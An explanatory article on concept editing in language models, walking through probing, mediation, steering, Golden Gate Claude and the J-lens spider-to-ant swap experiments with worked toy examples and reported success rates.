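# Editing concepts inside language models: what the spider-to-ant experiment and its relatives show about cause and effect

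## How a concept inside a language model can be found and changed

Concept editing is a family of experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A researcher changes some of the numbers a model is computing while it processes a text, then lets it finish. A well-chosen change replaces one idea with another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes an example. A model was completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

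The word "spider" did not appear in the sentence, so the edit seems to have altered a reasoning step that the model never wrote down. Whether it did depends on exactly what the researchers changed and how much a changed answer can prove.

### From text to a score for the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it scores how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process.

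Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. BERT-base, a small early model, has 768 numbers per position, and large models have thousands. The model has a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Within each layer, attention carries information between positions, and the rest of the layer works on each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and position for a given input. According to Gurnee and colleagues, an early activation mostly just records which token is at that position, while the one at the last layer contains the prediction.

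Getting that prediction out takes one more step, the unembedding: a fixed table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary token. Multiply the last activation by a row, entry by entry, add up the products, and the sum is that token's score. Suppose the last activation is (1, 2, 0), the row for "8" is (2, 1, 1) and the row for "6" is (1, 0, 3). Then "8" scores 4 and "6" scores 1. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities, and if these were the only two tokens, "8" would get about 95 percent. (Real models also rescale the activation first.)

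A language model's computation is ordinary arithmetic, so a researcher can pause it at any layer, overwrite some of the numbers, and let the remaining layers continue from there. This deliberate change is called an intervention.

### Two-hop questions

The spider sentence is a two-hop question. The obvious way to answer it is to identify an unnamed thing (the spider) and then recall a fact about it (eight legs). *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) gives another example, the currency of a given person's country, where the country is the unnamed thing. An intermediate concept is one the model must work out to reach the answer, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

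*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) expresses this in symbols. The first relation, "country of", maps an entity e₀, here the person, to an intermediate entity e₁ = r₀(e₀). The second, "currency of", maps e₁ to the answer, e₂ = r₁(e₁) = r₁(r₀(e₀)).

A model could answer without going through e₁, the spider. If its training text often mentioned web-spinning and eight legs together, it could have learned a direct association between them. *Layer-Order Inversion* treats it as unclear which route models take. Both routes lead to 8, so a correct answer doesn't show which one a model used.

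### A concept as a direction

Researchers now usually assume that a concept such as "spider" corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many of the thousands of numbers inside a language model. The pattern can be present weakly or strongly. Concepts mostly don't have a single number (a neuron) to themselves. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), describes how a single neuron commonly responds to unrelated things. For example, the same neuron might be sensitive to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

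Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The pattern for "spider" is (1, 1, 0), the pattern for "ant" is (1, −1, 0), and (0, 0, 1) stands for everything else. The activation (5, 3, 2) is then four parts spider, one part ant and two parts everything else. No single number gives the strength of "spider", because both animals contribute to the first and second numbers. We can recover it by multiplying the activation by (1, 1, 0), entry by entry, and adding the results to get 8. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the pattern, gives a strength of 4.

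Three numbers can hold only three patterns at right angles to one another, but thousands of numbers can hold a huge collection of patterns that are *almost* at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use this to store more concepts than they have numbers, which causes some interference. These are working assumptions with known exceptions. Mueller and colleagues point to days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle that a single direction describes badly.

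There are several ways to find a concept vector, a direction taken to stand for a concept:

- Averaging. In one of their experiments Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before a model's reply to a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts.
- Training a small classifier to detect the concept, and using the classifier's weights as the direction.
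- Training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts at a time. Each part has a direction, called a feature. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for; people label the features afterwards, from the texts on which they are active.
- The J-lens (Jacobian lens), the method behind the spider edit, which gives each vocabulary token a vector based on the average effect of activations on present and later outputs.

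These methods may produce different vectors for "spider". An experiment tests only the vector it used, and whether that vector represents "spider" is a separate question.

### Five interventions

Here is what the main kinds of intervention do to the toy activation (5, 3, 2), in which "spider" has strength 4 and "ant" has strength 1.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
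| Steering | Adds a multiple of a concept vector | Adding 3 × "ant" gives (8, 0, 2) |
| Ablation | Removes a concept vector's contribution | Removing "spider" gives (1, −1, 2) |
| Swap | Exchanges the strengths of two concept vectors and leaves the rest alone | "Spider" at 1 and "ant" at 4 gives (5, −3, 2) |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation, or part of it, with the one recorded on another input | A sentence about ants produced (4, −2, 7), so the result is (4, −2, 7) |
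| Clamping | Holds a chosen part of the activation fixed while something else changes | An edit at an earlier layer would have led to (2, 0, 6), with "spider" down at 1; holding "spider" at 4 gives (5, 3, 6) |

Steering toward "ant" leaves "spider" where it was, so the activation now contains both animals at full strength. Patching brings in everything else that the other sentence left in the activation, which is why the third number jumped from 2 to 7, and any of it could cause a new answer. Patching can still be a revealing test. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that pairs cities with the capitals of their countries. The prompt pairs Lausanne with Bern, then Florence with a blank. After the researchers patched in a representation of Canada from another prompt, the model put significant confidence on Ottawa, combining the new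 country with the original prompt's request for a capital.

Ablation can also mislead, because removing a concept can bias the output instead of making it neutral. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, edited the gender information in vectors representing short biographies, then used another network to turn the edited vectors back into text. When they moved women's biographies toward the male pattern, human readers took 82 percent of the results to be about men. When they only erased gender, readers took 66 percent to be about men, up from 11 percent before the edit. Presumably the text-generating network defaulted to men when the gender information was missing. A changed answer after an ablation can therefore reflect whatever the model substitutes for the missing concept.

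### Decoding a concept does not show that the model uses it

The classifier in the list above is called a probe. It takes an activation and predicts some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or, in the running example, whether the animal is a spider. If the probe predicts correctly on texts it was not trained on, the property is decodable from the activation.

When a probe detects a concept, it shows that the activation contains information the probe can read. Later layers may never use that information. It may just be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) names this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method.

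Probes can recover information that a model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense was useless for the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was about as accurate as probes on models trained with every tense. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 percent.

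In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the surrounding text. A probe trained on those activations could tell with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. The team removed the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat guessing. BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94 percent. Removing part of speech in the same way cut it from 94 to 62 percent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90. Both properties were easy to decode, but only part of speech mattered much to BERT's predictions.

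In that test, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as BERT's training does, removing information about phrase starts slightly lowered accuracy, by 0.8 percentage points. Whether a concept counts as "unused" therefore depends on the task.

The pattern also holds in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Ablating features that the model's answer was also sensitive to flipped 13 to 27 percent, depending on how many were removed, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. The 27 percent figure slightly overstates the difference. Across five repeats, the averages were 10.5 percent for features that the answer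 was also sensitive to and 5.9 percent for probe-only features, though the ordering was the same every time.

A concept can also affect a model's output when it is hard to decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count shapes. In the middle layers, probes could estimate the total only roughly from the activation at one shape's location, but patching that activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the model's count from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes read the total from the same location with over 90 percent accuracy, but patching there had no effect. The setting is small and artificial, but it shows that how well probes can decode a concept from an activation doesn't establish whether changing that activation will affect the output.

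Finding "spider" in a model's activations does not show whether the model would have answered differently without it. To find out, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the answer changes.

### Mediation in plain words

When one thing affects a second, which then affects a third, statisticians call the second a mediator. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug treats a disease but also gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin.

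For the spider question the proposed chain runs from the words "the animal that spins webs" to the intermediate concept "spider", and from there to "8". To test the second link, a researcher leaves the question as it is and changes only the middle. Mueller and colleagues write the resulting quantity, the indirect effect, as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the question, m is a measure of the output, such as the score of "8", z₁ is the mediator's natural value, and z₂ is the value the researcher writes in. The "do" marks a forced value. If "8" scores 4 in an ordinary run and 1 after the edit, the indirect effect is 3. In clamping, the researcher changes the question but holds the mediator at its old value, so any change that remains in the output must have come through another path.

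Models are far better subjects for this than patients. A patient who took the drug cannot also be the same patient who did not, while a model can process the identical sentence as often as anyone likes, with and without the edit. The doubt moves elsewhere: is the thing the researcher changed really "spider", and only "spider"? (Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal story correctly describes a complicated network, deals with that problem.)

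### History: 2020 to 2024

Researchers were already altering neurons and activations in 2017 and 2018, but according to Mueller and colleagues, the approach became more widespread with *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), who studied gender bias, mainly in versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this difference a given neuron accounted for, they kept the word "nurse" and set that neuron to the value it would have had for "man". A relatively small part of the network carried much of the effect. They tested neurons and attention heads (the units that move information between positions), and the method did not require any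 one of them to represent a concept.

A year later, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, edited a meaningful feature in BERT: whether a word lies inside a relative clause. Their method, AlterRep, changes the value of a feature while leaving the rest of the activation intact. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy," the blank needs "is" because it lies outside the clause about the officers. The team used probes to find eight directions in BERT that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them. They then pushed the activation at the blank across the boundary, as if the blank lay inside the clause. If BERT uses the boundary as English grammar requires, this edit should shift its prediction toward "are".

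The edits raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points from a base of about 8 percent, but only in the middle layers, although probes could decode the boundary in every layer. Ten random sets of directions produced no such pattern, and sentences in which both nouns had the same number barely changed, as expected, since either noun would take the same verb form. As a precaution, the probes were trained only on sentences with past-tense verbs, which (apart from "was" and "were") look the same in singular and plural, so the eight directions were unlikely to contain the answer itself. The possibility that an edit changes the answer directly, instead of the concept, has remained a concern in concept editing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two other lasting concerns about this type of method. An edit may leave traces of the old value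 behind, or it may damage related properties that it was not meant to change.

The demonstration that reached the public was much cruder. In May 2024, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. The team held this feature at ten times its highest normal value. They call this clamping, though with nothing else changing it is closer to very strong steering. The model normally said it had no physical form when asked about it. Anthropic reported that with the feature clamped, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

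Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours as "Golden Gate Claude". According to the *Golden Gate Claude* announcement, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When it wrote a love story, the story was about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, saved one of the model's recipes, in which the cook wipes away the fog and pours warm chocolate over the bridge.

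Anthropic concluded that such features "causally shape the model's behavior". The experiments partly support this, since an extreme setting of the bridge feature was enough to make the model keep talking about the bridge. In October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described these experiments as qualitative and tested steering more systematically. Another limitation is that a direction that only made bridge words more likely would also produce a lot of talk about the bridge, even if it played no part in how the model normally works out an answer. It is harder to explain in that way why a model answers "6" after an edit puts in "ant", because the output is a fact about ants and the word "ant" never appears.

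## The spider-to-ant experiment, step by step

Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's most likely next token was "8". The researchers used the J-lens to list the words each activation favored, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers. They then ran the sentence again, swapping "spider" and "ant" at every token position, and the most likely next token became "6".

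Editing every position prevents attention in a later layer from copying "spider" from an unedited word, such as "webs", to the end of the sentence. The model could still rebuild "spider" from the words "spins webs", which remain in the text. The researchers describe the swap as clamped, which presumably means they repeated it through a range of layers, so that any rebuilt "spider" turned into "ant" again.

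The paper uses "middle layers" to mean most of the model, from about layer 38 to layer 92 when layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. In this range, the J-lens returns recognizable concepts. In roughly the first third of the model it returns mostly noise, and in the last few layers it returns the token the model is about to write.

In a simpler experiment from the same paper, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The model was about to say "soccer", but when they swapped "soccer" for "rugby", it said "rugby". This showed that the "soccer" pattern affected the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the pattern could otherwise have been like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. But anything that made the model more likely to say "rugby" would have had the same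 effect. The leg question avoids this objection because its answer is a number, not the name of the animal swapped in.

The model might well have output "6" even if the edit had merely damaged "spider" and left a vague representation of a small crawling animal, because every insect has six legs. One question with one replacement can't rule this out, which is a good reason to try many questions with randomly chosen replacements, as the researchers later did.

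### Finding a direction for "spider"

To make the swap, the researchers needed a vector for "spider" and another for "ant". They got both from the J-lens. It estimates how moving an activation slightly in a given direction would change the words the model is likely to say, now or later in the text.

Adding a small change to h, the activation at some middle layer and position, also changes the activation at the last layer, because the remaining layers carry the change forward. For small changes, a table of slopes called a Jacobian gives the change at the last layer. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number at the last layer changes per unit change in the j-th number of h. For example, if each activation has only two numbers and the rows of the table are (1, 2) and (0, 1), adding (0, 0.1) to h changes the last activation by (0.2, 0.1).

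The unembedding then turns this movement into a change in each token's score. If its row for "spider" is (2, 1), the score of "spider" rises by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 (again leaving out the rescaling). Multiplying the row (2, 1) by the Jacobian combines the two steps and gives (2, 5), which produces the same answer directly: 2 × 0 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The vector (2, 5) is the J-lens vector for "spider" at this layer. The J-lens vector for every other token in the vocabulary is computed the same way.

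So far, this describes one text. The trouble with a single text is that its Jacobian mixes up two things: a general disposition to say a word, and whatever the model happens to be doing with the concept at that moment. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" should make the model more likely to say "eight". In a story about a haunted house it probably won't. To separate the two, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many texts and positions:

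J = E[∂h_final,q / ∂h_p], over texts, positions p, and positions q ≥ p.

Here h_p is the activation at the chosen layer and position p, h_final,q is the last activation at position q, and E is the average. The condition q ≥ p limits the average to effects on position p and later positions, because information in these models only flows forward through the text.

A made-up example shows why averaging helps. Suppose that strengthening a certain pattern raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in each of 1,000 texts. It also raises the score of "eight" by 2 in one of them, a question about legs, but has no effect on "eight" in the rest. The average effect is 0.5 on "spider" and 0.002 on "eight". In real texts, people writing about spiders do sometimes mention eight legs, so the vector could still contain a little of the answer. The researchers tested this possibility separately.

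They averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in a model's initial training. Ten sequences were enough to beat the two older lenses described below, and more data brought only modest improvements. A few texts with very large slopes could dominate an average, so the team also tried medians and got similar results. In Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.

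These steps don't require collecting texts about spiders, and each vector already has a name. However, the J-lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, which includes "spider" and "ant" but not "photosynthesis".

### Reading the middle layers

With J in hand, reading an activation takes one line:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h)).

Multiplying by J stands in for all the remaining layers. The norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the unembedding, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting the words by probability gives a ranked list. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all near the top, the activation favors these words, but the list doesn't show how they are related. In particular, it doesn't show that the model is counting the spider's legs.

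The J-lens is a modification of an older and simpler method, the logit lens, which feeds a middle activation straight into the unembedding. This is the same as setting J to the identity, the table that leaves every activation unchanged. In the two-number example, the vector for "spider" would then be the unembedding row, (2, 1), instead of (2, 5). The logit lens works well near the end of a model, where the remaining layers have little left to compute. Earlier layers may represent "spider" with a different pattern, which later layers turn into the one the unembedding reads.

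*J-Space* (2026), an explainer published a week after the paper, applied both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower of the layers shown, the logit lens gave filler such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. In the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", replaced it. A two-step answer would need this order, but this is a single prompt.

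Another alternative is the tuned lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) treats each layer as an update to a running guess about the next token. Researchers train a correction for each layer so that its readout best matches the model's final prediction. As a result, the tuned lens is the best of the three lenses at predicting the output but the worst at showing the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a two-hop prompt with the intermediate concept "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens already gave "red" at layer 38 and continued to do so in later layers. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

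*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, offers an explanation for why a Jacobian would work better than a trained prediction. Given that the model represents "basketball" now, a trained prediction estimates what it will represent at the end, which includes everything the later layers usually work out from basketball. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off this further work, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains. This is a helpful intuition, not a proof, because the later layers respond to small changes too, and the Jacobian includes their response.

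According to the same review, looking beyond the next token matters even more. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", models look up "basketball" and other facts, such as "Chicago", at the word "Jordan", several words before it is clear which fact is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to come directly after "Jordan" but likely to come eventually. In the paper's tests, versions of the J-lens that measure only the effect on the current position's prediction scored just slightly better than the logit lens. The review reports that the researchers still found these versions noticeably better in earlier layers, where the tests may not have captured the difference.

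A lens could be good at naming concepts and still point in a direction the model doesn't use. To check, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vector for the intermediate concept in two-hop questions. Removing the J-lens vector changed the model's output probabilities roughly twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. This is evidence that the J-lens finds directions closer to the ones the model computes with. It doesn't show how the model uses them, and an effect averaged over a thousand unrelated texts can't show that "spider" matters to the question about legs. To test that, the researchers had to change the "spider" concept while the model answered the question.

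### The swap in numbers

Write v_s for the vector of the old concept, "spider", and v_t for the vector of the new one, "ant". The swap is then

V = [v_s v_t], c = V⁺h, h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c).

V is the matrix whose columns are v_s and v_t. Multiplying the activation h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the coordinates c, which are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. σ swaps the two coordinates, and α is the strength of the edit, normally 1. The last formula converts the difference between the swapped and original coordinates back into an activation and adds it to h.

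In the toy activation of the previous section, "spider" and "ant" lay at right angles. The vectors for two small animals probably overlap in a real model, and the pseudoinverse is there to deal with the overlap. Suppose that

v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.3, 0.4, 5).

Only "ant" contributes to the second number. Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the activation contains 0.5 of "ant". This also adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the first number, and the remaining 2 comes from "spider". The coordinates are therefore (2, 0.5).

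Exchanging the two amounts gives 0.5 of "spider" and 2 of "ant". Half of v_s is (0.5, 0, 0), twice v_t is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and their sum is (1.7, 1.6, 0). Both vectors have 0 as their third number, so the third number of h stays 5, and h′ = (1.7, 1.6, 5).

A cruder method would multiply h by each vector, entry by entry, and add up the products, as the lens does when it scores words. That gives 2.3 for "spider" and 1.7 for "ant". "Ant" scores high mainly because its vector resembles the one for "spider". Swapping these scores as if they were the amounts of each vector in h would therefore add and remove the wrong amounts.

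Some of the paper's experiments use a double-strength swap, α = 2, which makes the same change twice over.

| | Before | Swap, α = 1 | Swap, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2.3, 0.4, 5) | (1.7, 1.6, 5) | (1.1, 2.8, 5) |
| Amount of "spider" | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Amount of "ant" | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

At double strength, the edit pushes "spider" below zero and makes "ant" far stronger than "spider" originally was, so it no longer simply exchanges the two. The edited activation is harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious what minus one unit of "spider" would mean.

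When an ordinary swap fails, Gurnee and colleagues report, the model usually keeps its original answer, while the new one often appears further down the list of likely tokens. They take this to mean that the edit pushed the activation in the right direction but not far enough. The review suggests that this happens because a J-lens vector only approximates the model's own direction for a concept, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind. Overshooting, by setting α above 1, can compensate, but it also amplifies any errors in the vector. A new answer at α = 2 is weaker evidence than the same answer at α = 1, because the edited activation is more likely to be one that the model would never produce by itself.

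### What the swap leaves alone

The 5 in the example stands for the part of the activation that the swap leaves unchanged. A real activation has thousands of numbers per position, and this part is nearly all of it, because the swap changes nothing at right angles to the plane defined by the two vectors. The sentence and the model's weights also stay the same. Once the editing stops, the remaining layers run as usual, and their processing of the edited activation changes the answer from "8" to "6".

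The swap can also change the scores of concepts other than "spider" and "ant". Suppose "insect" has the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). Multiplying and adding gives it a score of 4.24 before the ordinary swap and 4.96 after it. The score changes because the vector lies partly in the plane where the swap takes place. This might even be welcome for "insect", but it would be a problem if the vector for "six" overlapped with the plane in the same way, because the researchers would then have inserted part of the answer along with "ant".

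The same overlap affects what the swap removes. The calculation describes the activation using only two words, so anything else that resembles "spider", such as "web" or "tarantula", may count toward the amount of "spider". The edit is geometrically precise, but it may remove some of these related meanings along with "spider".

For other experiments, the researchers wanted to list all the words in an activation, so they defined the J-space. There are more J-lens vectors than numbers in the activation. Almost any activation can therefore be written as a mixture of words, in many different ways, if the mixture can use any number of vectors in positive or negative amounts. To prevent this, the researchers allow only a few vectors in a mixture, typically no more than 25, and no negative amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as such a mixture.

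A two-dimensional example uses the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If a mixture can use only one of them, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. If it can use two, the J-space consists of three wedges that together cover the plane. With thousands of dimensions and a limit of 25 vectors per mixture, the corresponding wedges, called cones, leave most of the space uncovered. The name "J-space" is slightly misleading, because the sum of two activations in the set can require too many words to belong to it.

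To set the limit of 25, the team kept adding J-lens vectors to their approximation of an activation until another one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. A real activation is rarely in the J-space, so the researchers split it into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. The component accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations. The spider swap uses only two J-lens vectors and the pseudoinverse, so it doesn't depend on the J-space.

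### A rhyme, an antonym and a choice

The paper describes three more edits of this kind, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

The model was completing a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light". The swap therefore changed a word that the researchers had not edited and that came before the rhyme. This is what we would expect if the model picks its rhyme in advance and then chooses words that lead up to it. The review interprets the result this way and finds no good alternative.

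I think a modest alternative remains.

"Morning light" is a common phrase, and the vectors for "morning" and "light" may overlap. If they do, adding "light" would favor "morning" directly, without planning. One couplet isn't enough to tell whether planning or this overlap produced "morning". Anthropic writes in its summary that "the whole line changes", but in this example the reported change is to the last two words.

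In the second case, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长 ("long"). The researchers conclude that the model works out the antonym partly in English and then translates it.

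This edit provides weaker evidence about intermediate steps than the others. "Big" and 大 mean the same thing, so the edit inserts a translation of the new answer, whereas "ant" is not a translation of "6". The review adds two technical doubts. First, the vectors for a word in English and in Chinese are probably similar, differing mostly by something that marks the language, so editing one may also affect the other. Second, English words may have somewhat longer vectors in the unembedding, which would rank them higher whether or not the model favors English. The review still leans toward the researchers' reading but calls the result only "mildly interesting".

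The third case involves a choice between two options, A and B. The researchers showed the model a history of choices that ended in A and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with a single letter. It should answer A if happy and B if sad. At the prompt's final period, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. The instructions mentioned both strategies, unlike the unspoken "spider", but the model still had to work out which one applied.

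The researchers then swapped the strategy vectors between the two versions. The happy model now answered B, and the sad one answered A. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence than either alone. An edit that merely pushed the model toward the letter B would explain the first result but make the second less likely, and a push toward A would do the reverse. "Switch" doesn't name a letter, so the model has to combine it with the previous choice to reach an answer, much as it has to combine "ant" with a question about legs. The review describes this as one of the most convincing results in the paper, because there would be no obvious reason for a model that only predicted the next token to store a strategy at a period.

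## How often the swap works across many questions

Researchers choose which examples to print, so a few striking edits don't show how often such edits work. Gurnee and colleagues tested the swap on 50 two-hop factual questions, each with a single-token intermediate concept. They replaced each concept with one drawn at random from the same category, such as one country with another. After the swap, the answer implied by the new concept became the model's most likely output in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

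These figures are more informative than the spider example, in which any insect would have led to 6, because the concept is drawn at random and the edit has to produce the answer that belongs to it. Fifty questions is still a small sample. A rate of 70 percent, or 35 out of 50, is compatible with a true rate from about 56 to 81 percent, and the gap between Haiku and the two larger models could be due to chance.

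### What top-1 success counts

These percentages measure top-1 success, which counts a swap as successful only if the new answer becomes the model's most likely one. A swap that lifts "6" from 400th place to second, just behind "8", counts as a failure, and one that puts "6" narrowly ahead of "8" counts the same as one that makes "6" nearly certain. Even a perfect edit would fail the test if the model hasn't learned the relevant fact about the new concept, such as that a woodlouse has 14 legs. The percentages may therefore understate how often the swap changes the concept. They also don't show how a successful edit produced the new answer.

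An edit unrelated to the new concept would rarely pass. The vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, but that exaggerates the difficulty, because a slightly damaged model would probably still answer a question about capitals with a capital. Suppose the damage makes the model lose its original answer and guess among ten plausible ones. It would then hit the required answer about 5 times in 50, and the odds against 35 hits would be astronomical. (Questions about legs may come close to this, since few numbers are plausible. Questions about capitals have nearly 200 possible answers.)

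Random edits seem to do even worse than guessing. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports an independent test on Google's Gemma 3 4B that changed activations by the same amount as a concept swap, but in a random direction. At most 1 percent of these edits produced the predicted answer to a factual question.

### One edit, many questions

A success rate over 50 different questions does not establish what each vector contains. The vector for "China" could include some of "Beijing", in which case it would give the right answer to a question about capitals without the model looking anything up. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same edit to several questions. In sentences such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of", they swapped "France" for "China" at every token position through a band of middle layers. The model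 answered with China's capital, language and continent.

The edit is identical in all three sentences, so the differences between the answers must come from how the model combines "China" with the question. Traces of "Beijing" hidden in the edit can't explain them, because they would push the model toward "Beijing" every time, including in the sentence about language.

The many-questions test alone leaves open another explanation, which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote the review discussed in the previous section, describes in his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The pattern for "Paris" might be roughly the pattern for "France" plus a pattern for "is a capital". A model could then work out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, without a second step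 to look up a fact about France. Replacing "France" with "China" would turn the sum into "Beijing", and the same arithmetic would work for languages and continents. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, based on further experiments.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four concepts. Four concepts make 12 ordered pairs (France to China, China to France, and so on), so each of the 16 questions had 12 swaps, for 192 in all. At ordinary strength, 76 of the swaps succeeded.

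| Category | Successful swaps | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 | 88% |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 | 35% |
| Number words | 0 of 48 | 0% |
| All | 76 of 192 | 40% |

The swap rarely worked for animals and worked more often for months. The 40 percent average describes none of the categories well. The 70 percent from the two-hop test must also depend on the mix of questions, and would presumably have been higher with more questions about countries and lower with more about numbers. The 192 swaps also involve only 16 concepts, so one badly fitting vector could make many of them fail.

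The best-known edit of this kind replaces one animal with another, which is a little awkward. But in the spider question the model has to infer the animal, while in the 192 swaps the concept is a word in the prompt. A model can start retrieving facts about a written word in its first layers, so it may already have part of the answer when the swap begins.

When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swap, successes rose from 76 to 101. This fits their view that many failed edits were too weak, but 91 swaps failed even at double strength.

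### Why some swaps fail

The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present before the edit. Gurnee and colleagues measured this presence with the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the previous section's example, the activation (2.3, 0.4, 5) has a length of about 5.5 and the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), so the cosine is 2.3 / 5.5, or about 0.42. The team averaged the cosine over the positions of the word itself and of the answer, and called the result the concept's workspace loading. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

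This pattern is partly a result of the method. A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts, so it can change each amount only by the difference between them. In the example, the activation contained 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", so the swap moved 1.5 units from one to the other. If the amounts had been 0.2 and 0.1, it would have moved only 0.1, a fifteenth as much. If the model stores a concept mostly in some other direction, a small edit will often fail even if the model relies on that concept, so a failed swap is much weaker evidence than a successful one.

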